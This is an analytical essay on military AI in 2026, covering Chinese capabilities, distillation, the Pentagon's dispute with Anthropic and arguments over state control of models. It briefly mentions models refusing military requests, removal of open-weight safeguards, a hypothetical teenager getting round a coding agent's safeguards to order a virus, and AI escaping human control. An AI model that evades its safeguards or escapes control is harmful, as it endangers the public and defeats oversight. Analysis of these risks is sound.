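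In July 2026, researchers from the People's Armed Police, a force under the same command as the PLA, wrote that the Chinese military's models mainly answer questions and generate text, that they are still well behind foreign ones, and that offensive uses in combat are at an exploratory stage. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *중 연구진 “중국 군사용 AI, 외국에 비해 성능 크게 떨어져”* summarises their paper, which the South China Morning Post had reported. The researchers had a reason to stress the weaknesses because they were arguing for more investment, but their assessment is more informative than a sales brochure because they were criticising their own side.

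The same article mentions a more advanced system. Chinese state television reported that the air force uses "intelligent" strike-planning software in large exercises to select targets, assign weapons and decide the order of attack, and that the software had coordinated strikes by more than 100 tactical units. If the report is accurate, the air force regularly uses a planning system well beyond the prototypes in the DASH experiments. But state television had strong reason to present the software favorably, and it may perform differently in war than in exercises. The account doesn't mention a language model, and this kind of planning doesn't require one.

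### How far open-weight models trail

The *lag* is the time between a closed model first reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI puts it at about four months overall. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives three months and says frontier abilities reach consumer hardware within a year. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking, and the institute warns against applying it to other abilities.

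In September 2026, an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete exploits on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. A joint report with the House select committee on China, House Homeland Security Committee (2026), cites this result and adds that the US standards institute NIST considers Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

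Anthropic had announced Mythos five months earlier. That gap is within AISI's range, so the result looks more like a continuation of the existing trend than a sudden jump, although the committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind". "Comparable" is also ambiguous, because a model could match Mythos at writing individual exploits without matching it at finding new flaws or crossing a whole simulated network.

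How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the task. In a task like attacking AISI's Zero Energy network, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed but GPT-6 Astra succeeded, a rival four months behind might be unable to do something that its opponent does reliably. But on WARBENCH's written planning scenarios, a large open-weight model came fairly close to the best closed one. A PLA staff with good data and a slightly weaker model could easily do better than an opponent with the best model and poor data.

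Someone has already used an open-weight model in a serious attack. In late September and early October 2026, an intruder broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese tool for testing network security that included a DeepSeek model. Both the model and much of the scaffolding were available to anyone.

### Distillation

Chinese developers can also gain from American models whose weights nobody has released. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, keeps the answers, and trains the student to produce the same text. For questions x₁, x₂ and so on, with the teacher's answers y₁, y₂ and so on, the training reduces

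L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. The sum falls as the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. If the answers include worked reasoning, the student can learn some of the method as well as the conclusions.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. Chip controls don't stop it, because only text crosses the border and the weights stay in the teacher's data centre. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 Stanford project that imitated a leading model's behaviour for about $600. The project trained Meta's Llama on answers from an OpenAI model, though Elbaum mistakenly names Llama as the teacher. The $600 also left out the cost of training Llama itself, which Elbaum puts at $82,000. Distillation was this cheap because the team already had a capable model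 to start from, and open-weight models now give everyone a much better starting point.

Chinese companies reportedly distil on a far larger scale. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to send Claude millions of requests. The Trump administration has claimed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 copied abilities from Anthropic's Fable, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. The Chinese government has rejected such accusations in a press release, available in translation on CSET's *Reports* page.

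Military researchers distil models too. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, in which researchers with military links had trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* explains that the distilled models are typically small and specialised, need less computing power and can run locally. Running locally is useful on a ship or in a vehicle with no reliable link to a data centre. The papers show that the researchers used the technique, but not that the resulting models worked in the field.

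It is much harder to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Elbaum thinks it very likely accounts for a significant part, because China has only about 15% of the world's high-end AI computing power, too little to discover everything by trial and error. This argument by elimination does not rule out other explanations. Dotterrer notes that developers publish many of their methods, and that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about a factor of three each year. DeepSeek combined published Western techniques under tight limits on computing power. China would therefore have caught up to some extent even if American companies had blocked every fraudulent account.

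### What a rival still has to supply

A student model can learn how its teacher reasons about a target list, but not where a particular missile battery is now, because the teacher doesn't have that information. Elbaum argues that once both sides have similar models, the advantage will depend on fresh data from the area of operations and the work of connecting models to forces. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue that restricting weights or computing power will do little to stop military use, and that governments should pay more attention to data. They also warn that commercial models may have absorbed personal information that helps an adversary find and track people. A downloaded model could therefore contain some intelligence about people, though it would be patchy and increasingly out of date.

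The PLA can collect data on its own weapons, so its more serious shortage may be combat experience. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has nothing like Ukraine's archive of combat footage and no recent campaign to check its planning software against. The CSET research also describes operational experience and computing power as remaining American advantages, according to The Decoder, though it argues that slow purchasing and disputes with AI companies are weakening the US position.

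A shortage of skilled people is another constraint. The Armed Police researchers wrote that the Chinese military has too few AI specialists, and that those it hires from industry often know too little about military work. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA wants decision-support software partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Such software could help with routine decisions, but officers who could not write a good plan themselves are less likely to notice subtle faults like those in the DASH-2 plans. Commanders who expect subordinates to follow the system may also hear less about its mistakes, though public documents show little about how Chinese units behave in practice.

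Chinese experts also have doubts about the testing. Cheung and Lau cite evaluations by defence institutes that found unsteady response times, results that were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and samples too small to support firm conclusions. Published claims sometimes conflict. One Chinese paper says DeepSeek is small enough to run on a drone, while experts at the PLA's artillery academy say its R1 model is far too large for small uncrewed platforms. They may be describing different versions, and a purchasing officer would need to know which ones.

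The PLA can overcome these obstacles by training officers, running larger tests and collecting better data, none of which requires American permission. Dotterrer therefore expects the advantage to go to whichever side puts new models into service fastest. The Pentagon now aims to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release, but replacing Claude in Maven took months. If an equivalent open-weight model appears four months after a commercial release, a force that takes seven months to install the commercial model may put it into service after its rival has downloaded the equivalent.

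## What the US government tried to control in 2026

While the Pentagon was trying to install new models faster, other US officials were deciding how much control to take over the companies that make them. Their two most forceful actions of 2026 were both against Anthropic. The government barred the company's models from military contracts, and for 18 days it stopped foreigners from using two of them. Otherwise it relied mostly on purchases, voluntary agreements and rules for the armed forces themselves. The main actions affected different layers between a model and a military result:

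| Action | What it affected | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| January: Pentagon AI strategy | Contract terms, context and integration | Within the Pentagon |
| March: Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | The model | Yes |
| May: agreements with eight companies | Supply of models for classified networks | By contract |
| 2 June: executive order on testing | The model | No |
| 12–30 June: export controls on two Claude models | Access to the model | Yes |
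| 29 September: White House accord | Companies' internal controls | No |
| October: Super Intelligence Force | Coordination within government | No |
| Pending: defence bill | Weapons and the staff who use them | If enacted |

### The dispute over military use of Claude

The military was already using Claude widely when the dispute began. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic and three other US companies each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The terms became a problem in January 2026 with the Pentagon's new AI strategy. Defense One (2026) reports that the strategy gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language meant the military could use a model for anything the law allows, and the supplier could not add stricter limits.

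Anthropic wanted two exceptions. It said that frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians, and that mass domestic surveillance violates Americans' fundamental rights. Better models might eventually resolve the first objection, but not the second. The company did not oppose military work in general. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

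The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no say in which lawful operations the military carries out. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, its spokesman, Parnell, called access for "all lawful purposes" a common-sense request that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations and putting troops at risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later described Anthropic's restrictions as much wider than the company had. In an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to many defence contractors. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a company's standard terms can prohibit more uses than the exceptions it insists on in a negotiation.

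The talks failed, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Fortune (2026) reports that he also accused the company of endangering troops. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He added that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

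A ban that broad could have cost Anthropic far more than its Pentagon contract. The contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1.4% of a year's revenue at the company's February rate of $14 billion a year. Tabarrok expected governments to be ordinary customers for AI, and often not the largest. But a small customer has little bargaining power, which may be one reason the Pentagon did not just take its business elsewhere.

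### Two laws, two court rulings

Hegseth made the designation on 3 March under two laws that define the risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the danger that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The other law, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covers the danger that "any person" will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California over the Section 3252 designation and in Washington over the FASCSA designation.

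Anthropic won in California. In March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation and the president's order to agencies. On 27 August, she permanently struck down the designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. She ruled that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's First and Fifth Amendment rights, and found that the Pentagon had wanted to make "a public example" of the company.

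On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The second point is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement, although warning that an operation would break a contract differs from objecting to it. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA also required malicious intent, which neither court had found.

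The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin saw the action as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon acted because the company refused to accept a contract term, not because of its advocacy on AI safety.

A military staff can plan to use another model for a task that the contract excludes, but a refusal that comes from training can be a surprise, as Cloudflare found with Mythos. Removing the exceptions from the contract would not prevent such surprises, so the Pentagon would also have to test the model thoroughly on military requests and get the developer to correct any refusals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that Anthropic later resolved the refusals in the court record.

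The ruling treats the model itself as a possible danger. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the delivered version, but the judges thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. If they are right, securing the network around a model is not sufficient, because the developer's choices are already in the weights. The same reasoning could in principle apply to the Pentagon's other suppliers, since every developer makes such choices. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use a law aimed at hostile suppliers against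 domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

Together the rulings allow the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's products from its own systems and contracts, but not to stop its contractors from doing other business with the company. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*).

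The government told the court on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need a rehearing. Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse generalises from only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive.

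Civilian agencies can still use Claude. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes an agreement of 27 October that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount. Anthropic says about 500 of them use the model. The government has some reason to treat military and civilian use differently, since a refusal by the model might lead to deaths during an air operation but would usually delay an office worker by only a few minutes.

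### Several suppliers on classified networks

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from Google, xAI and six other technology companies on its classified systems, but not from Anthropic. *AI AND THE DOD*, by garymarklevin, appears to reproduce a statement in which the department promises an architecture that prevents "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a supplier the department could not easily replace.

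Under this policy, the government treats the model as replaceable and seeks to own the surrounding networks and data, much as Tabarrok expected. The policy also strengthens the Pentagon's position in the next contract dispute, although replacing Claude took months. However, having several suppliers does not help if their models share a fault. For example, the commercial models in WARBENCH all refused the scenarios connected to the Arab-Israeli conflict.

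The January strategy was also meant to make new models easier to install. Before software can run on a military network, an official has to grant it an "authority to operate", and different parts of the department may repeat the same checks. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Hegseth wanted offices to accept one another's approvals. The 30-day target for fielding new models depends heavily on removing approval delays, which are unrelated to what the models can do.

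MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. With its own data centres, the government could decide where military models run and who can access them, while the companies would still own the models. But the request was part of a $350 billion package that seemed to have reached a dead end in Congress, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

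### Limits on release

Anthropic itself set the first important limit on access in 2026 when it chose in April to give Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners. In May, Michael called the model "a separate national security moment" and said the whole government was dealing with it, even though the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products from its own systems.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed officials to set up a voluntary framework for the government and companies to evaluate frontier models. A week later Anthropic, in collaboration with the government, released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It also released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public.

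Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic switched them off for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June. The order aimed to secure the models themselves, even though customers could only send them requests and never received the weights. It also shows that such controls can affect people they don't target, since American customers lost access too, including the defenders Anthropic had chosen to help.

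OpenAI also limited its most capable hacking model, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The company announced this limit itself, but made the decision under government influence. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that the companies were offering ideas in order to protect their federal contracts. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a limit comes from a company's own caution and how much from its wish to please the government as a customer. Lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

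A proposal in *War on the Rocks*, an online defence magazine, would make this contact more regular, with Pentagon liaisons to the AI companies and a staggered release of new models. Early access would let the military prepare its scaffolding before a model reached everyone else, and give defenders time to repair software before attackers had the same tool. But the benefit would depend on how long the delay lasted and how quickly the military could put the model to use. If connecting a model to classified systems takes seven months, a one-month delay would still give the public the model six months before the military could use it on those systems.

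The government was less strict about the chips that train and run models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. No chips had been delivered by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200, the main chip involved. The department had therefore approved chips that Chinese companies could have used to train their own models, a month before it stopped all foreigners from using two American ones. In November it issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres.

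### Training models on classified data

The January strategy was also meant to make more context available. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the strategy called for linked catalogues of the Pentagon's data and let the department's AI office order the release of any of that data to qualifying users with a security clearance. This could help with the data problems companies had in the DASH experiments. The data would still be separate from the model, and officials could decide who saw it.

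The Pentagon has reportedly planned to go further and let companies train models on classified data, which would store some of that data in the models' weights.

With retrieval, the technique described in the last section, a secret report stays in a database. When an analyst asks about a missile base, the software can check the analyst's clearance before it passes the report to the model. An administrator can also correct or delete the report, and the analyst can see which document an answer came from. Training instead makes many small changes to the model's parameters, and afterwards no particular part of the model contains the report. Suppose one of the training documents came from a spy inside the base, and the analyst had clearance for satellite images but not for that source. The model might still use what it had learned from the document, possibly without the analyst noticing or the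 software detecting it.

The safest rule would therefore be to classify such a model at the same level as the most sensitive document in its training data. That would limit how many people could use it. Training on secret documents would also make the weights more valuable to a thief, who would get incomplete and unreliable versions of some of the secrets along with the model's general abilities.

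Errors would also be harder to correct. If a model had learned in training that the school in Minab was a Revolutionary Guard facility, correcting the database might not have changed its answers. The developers would have had to retrain it or make sure it prioritized newer records.

LoRA could keep some of the separation. The original weights could remain an ordinary commercial model, while the two small added tables held what the model had learned from secret data. The Pentagon could store those tables securely and make a separate pair for each group of users. But a model using one pair could still mix information from all the documents used to train it, so everyone in a group would need the same clearance.

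The plan could also conflict with the wish to avoid dependence on one vendor. Any company's model can use a document in a database, but what one model learns from that document does not transfer directly to another, so the Pentagon would have to repeat the training if it changed supplier. The company's engineers would probably also need clearances and guarded facilities to work with the data. These measures would be close to the security Aschenbrenner proposed inside laboratories, but the government could apply them only to the military versions and leave the commercial ones open.

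### Voluntary oversight

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal force, so a company could legally ignore an auditor's findings. It mainly concerns how the developers run themselves, so it does little to control the scaffolding their customers build.

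On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the new term. The new wording restricts no one, but the definition might matter later if Congress or an agency used it to decide which models a rule covers.

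On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Michael and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) adds that it will examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better.

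Binding rules for developers would have to come mainly from Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that members of both parties support a compulsory framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump can veto what they pass. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting one of the main proposals, the FRONTIER Act. The new version would require more reporting of safety incidents and would mandate audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The bill's Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

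### The defence bill

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for weapons that use AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. The rules broadly endorse autonomous weapons but require "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the Pentagon's own policy already used without clearly defining it. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft tries to make the phrase more specific by requiring that people be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system must also keep records of the data and reasoning behind its choice of targets, which would help investigators of a strike like the one in Minab.

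These rules apply to the weapon and the people who use it, whichever AI model the weapon uses. The draft would also set up a central record of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the draft would not. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, but the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

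The bill partly overlaps with Anthropic's two exceptions. It would regulate autonomous weapons without prohibiting them, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in competing Democratic proposals. It would give Anthropic only part of what the company wanted, but it would apply to every supplier. Under an "any lawful use" contract, a new legal limit on the military also limits how it may use the model, without any company having to negotiate for that limit.

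Congress had not finished the defence bill by 1 December. House leaders of both parties wanted to add limits on chip exports, and one updated proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Senate committee had also recommended a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. In a memo published on 3 December, the Pentagon targeted October 2027 for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, but *Defense Daily* reported that support for the command in the bill looked weak.

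## Whether the need for scaffolding weakens the case for state control

Apart from its actions against Anthropic, the US government in 2026 behaved much as Tabarrok expected, as a demanding customer that left AI models in private hands. Whether that was wise is a separate question. Tabarrok's case for leaving the models alone comes down to four claims:

1. A model needs a lot of scaffolding before it is useful to an armed force.
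2. Rivals cannot easily build that scaffolding themselves.
3. A state can keep its own scaffolding secret.
4. A state that does so has no other reason to control the models.

If all four claims are true, his conclusion follows. He never states the fourth, but he needs it, because he discusses only secrets and technological superiority. Even if one of the claims is false, it doesn't follow that the state should take over the laboratories, since a takeover might do more harm than good.

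### How long models will need scaffolding

A hacker needs to add very little to a good model, but a staff choosing targets depends on work that took other people years. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and International Security* that the national security experts they interviewed for OpenAI often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, compared AI to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) said that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs. They mainly blamed a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement. But these are faults of one government rather than properties of the technology, so a rival with quicker officials could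 put the same model to use sooner.

Weapons research may also need less scaffolding than Tabarrok assumes. Generous and colleagues consider problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break many codes. A team of six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, would cost $1.44 million a year and might produce only one promising idea in that time, even if it were very efficient. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms for a few hundred dollars, so the search makes sense even if each candidate has a tiny chance of success. The agents would need a harness and a checking program, but probably no secret data.

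Most military inventions are harder to check than an algorithm. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, which could expose submarines that their designers expected to stay hidden until late in this century. But someone would still have to build the sensors and test them at sea, and AI would speed up that work less.

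Aschenbrenner's account of unhobbling implies that the need for scaffolding will shrink. He is probably right about harnesses and much of the work of preparing context, which newer models can increasingly do themselves. But a better model would still need current information, a network connection, permission to act, and aircraft or missiles. So scaffolding may take much less work while an armed force still has to supply nearly as many things.

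### An invented calculation about what to guard

Whether guarding the scaffolding is enough depends on how it combines with the model. Suppose each is scored from 1 (very poor) to 10 (the best available today). The military effect might depend on the product of the two scores, which would make them what economists call complements. Or it might depend on the sum, so that more of one makes up for less of the other, which would make them substitutes. The numbers here are invented, and the last column multiplies the sum by five so that both columns start at 100.

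| What the rival has | Model score | Scaffolding score | Effect if they multiply | Effect if they substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, good scaffolding | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Good model, poor scaffolding | 10 | 1 | 10 | 55 |
| Poor model, good scaffolding | 1 | 10 | 10 | 55 |
| Much better future model, poor scaffolding | 19 | 1 | 19 | 100 |

If the effects of the model and the scaffolding multiply, a rival with only one of the two in good form gets a tenth of the full effect, so the state can guard whichever is easier to guard. Tabarrok's advice then works, and keeps working as models improve, because the future model takes a rival without good scaffolding only from 10 to 19. The same model would take a state with good scaffolding from 100 to 190, so that state has little to fear from a general release.

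If scaffolding and model capability substitute for each other, a state that guards its scaffolding still leaves a rival with more than half the effect, and a future model gives the rival the rest. The state then has to slow the rival's access to better models or accept that its advantage is temporary.

In practice, a harness mostly substitutes for model capability, because training can replace it, while context and authority mostly complement it. Hacking is therefore closer to the last column, and choosing targets is closer to the column before it. Even where capability and scaffolding multiply, guarding the scaffolding works only if the rival cannot make its own. A rival that raises its scaffolding score from 1 to 8 gets an effect of 80 without stealing anything.

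### Whether rivals can make their own

An engineer at an AI start-up made this objection in a comment on Tabarrok's post. A few engineers there had built fairly effective scaffolding in a few months, so scaffolding seemed a poor candidate for the step that the United States could stop China from reproducing. The engineer thought that making the chips and assembling a training cluster worth something like $100 billion, as Aschenbrenner proposed, was a better one. Uranium enrichment was the comparable step for the atomic bomb, because it was hard to do and fairly easy to monitor.

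Much of Aschenbrenner's security programme follows from this claim about cost, because a rival that stole the weights could skip the expensive step, and a rival that stole the training methods could carry it out for less money.

Aaron Scher asked Tabarrok whether the safety would come from rivals failing to discover or steal the techniques for unhobbling a model, or from the difficulty of fitting AI into an economy. Scher would restrict both the development of models and their integration, with more effort on whichever is more expensive or more excludable. He was unsure which that was, because the concentration of chip production in a few places favoured controls on development, but integrating AI across a whole economy also looked very expensive.

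Whether a country can deny an input to others seems to matter more than how expensive the input is. Training thousands of officers and connecting old military systems costs a great deal, but no country can stop another from doing it. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so a government can cut off a buyer, at least for a while. Chips also matter after training. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a country's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. Two countries with the same model could therefore have very different numbers of automated workers. Restricting chips has limits, however, because a team can run an adapted open-weight model on a handful of them, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones.

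The engineer's few months of work also covered only the easy part. A start-up can write a harness, but it cannot supply an armed force with good intelligence or good commanders. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that cheaper statistical prediction, which they take commercial AI to provide, raises the value of the data that prediction requires and of the judgment that determines what the predictions are for. They doubt that war supplies either as reliably as business does.

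A simple case shows what judgment adds. A drone has found a vehicle that is a missile launcher with probability p and a civilian truck otherwise. Suppose a commander values destroying a launcher at +10, destroying a truck at −100 and waiting at 0. Striking is better than waiting if

10p − 100(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above about 91%. A commander who puts the truck at −1,000 needs p to be above 99%. A better model produces a better estimate of p, but that does not settle which commander has the right values. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, an economics paper, analyses the same kind of choice between a risky action and a safe one. It finds that prediction and judgment are complements, but only as long as judgment is not too difficult. In a news release from Georgia Tech, Lindsay left open whether some parts of judgment can themselves be automated.

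The argument about complements supports Tabarrok's view that a model alone is not enough, but it gives much less support to the idea that a state can deny rivals the complements. For example, China's lack of recent combat experience gives the United States an advantage that American secrecy rules did not create and cannot preserve.

Jeffrey Ding, who wrote *Engines of Power* with Dafoe, reaches a similar view from economic history. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. Schools and training helped them do this by widening the pool of skilled people. According to Lawfare, Ding also thinks China is much worse at spreading technology than people assume. If so,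 the United States could stay ahead by training people and using AI widely, even if both sides had equally good models. Tight controls on models might even hurt the United States by slowing adoption at home.

Ding's examples played out over decades, which is a long time in a military competition. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, argues that armed forces will adopt AI much faster than civilian industries adopted electricity. A hospital hesitates because it would bear the consequences of a mistake, whereas a defence ministry fears falling behind an opponent. Taxpayers cover the ministry's failed projects, and civilians in the war zone suffer many of the worst errors. The Pentagon's January strategy even threatens the budgets of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. Sullivan shows convincingly that armed forces have reasons to hurry, but they may install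 AI badly as a result, so the speed of adoption is weak evidence of how soon a rival will have scaffolding that works.

### What a state can keep secret

Tabarrok's argument about context is well supported, because governments already kept most of it secret and it goes out of date so quickly that a thief would have to keep stealing it.

The harness is harder to protect because contractors write it, their engineers change jobs, and the basic designs are public. Using AI may also create more places where secrets can leak. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex, and data and judgment to become attractive targets. An opponent could steal or corrupt the data, and corrupting them might do more damage because staff would go on relying on them.

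Tabarrok wants to leave the models open and keep the scaffolding secret, but some models are now very good at breaking into computers, which he could hardly have foreseen in 2024. Releasing such a model to everyone makes the scaffolding harder to protect, at least on networks that an attacker can reach. Defenders get the same model, so the net effect is uncertain. Still, a state deciding how open the models should be has to consider how they affect the security of its other secrets.

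Secrecy also makes AI mistakes harder to catch. Sullivan reports that AI tools helped Israel's armed forces go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to identifying 100 a day. That is about 730 times the earlier rate, though much of the difference must come from fighting a full-scale war. Because targeting systems like these are classified, nobody outside can check how often the tools were wrong, whereas a judge can notice when a chatbot invents a legal precedent.

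### Reasons for control that do not depend on scaffolding

Even if Tabarrok were right about rivals, a state might want to control models for other reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two threats besides rival states: AI systems that escape human control, and "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states.

A terrorist group would not need to connect a model to an air force to do serious harm with it. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economist Noah Smith imagines an angry teenager who gets round a coding agent's safeguards and has it arrange for a laboratory to make a dangerous virus. The example is speculative, and it still involves some scaffolding, because the agent would have to find a laboratory that did not check the order. But the group would need to succeed only once, and keeping the Pentagon's software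 secret would not prevent that.

In late 2025, Generous and colleagues did not think AI yet let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a whole society, but they knew of no satisfactory response if that changed. Safeguards inside models are brittle, and no government can control what other countries release. Smith compares AI agents with cars, which can also kill a crowd but are allowed because banning them would wreck the economy. The comparison suggests licences and safety rules for a product that almost everyone can buy, but does not by itself suggest state ownership.

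Loss of control can happen before any customer has added anything to an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues, like Aschenbrenner, worry especially about AI systems that improve their successors too fast for people to follow. This would happen inside a laboratory, so controls on the later, military stages would come too late. Putting a government in charge may not reduce the danger if that government is racing a rival. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* criticises Anthropic for merging the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive lead over China, since someone can accept the first and reject the second. The more often American companies combine these claims, the more reason China has to regard those companies as part of a US security project.

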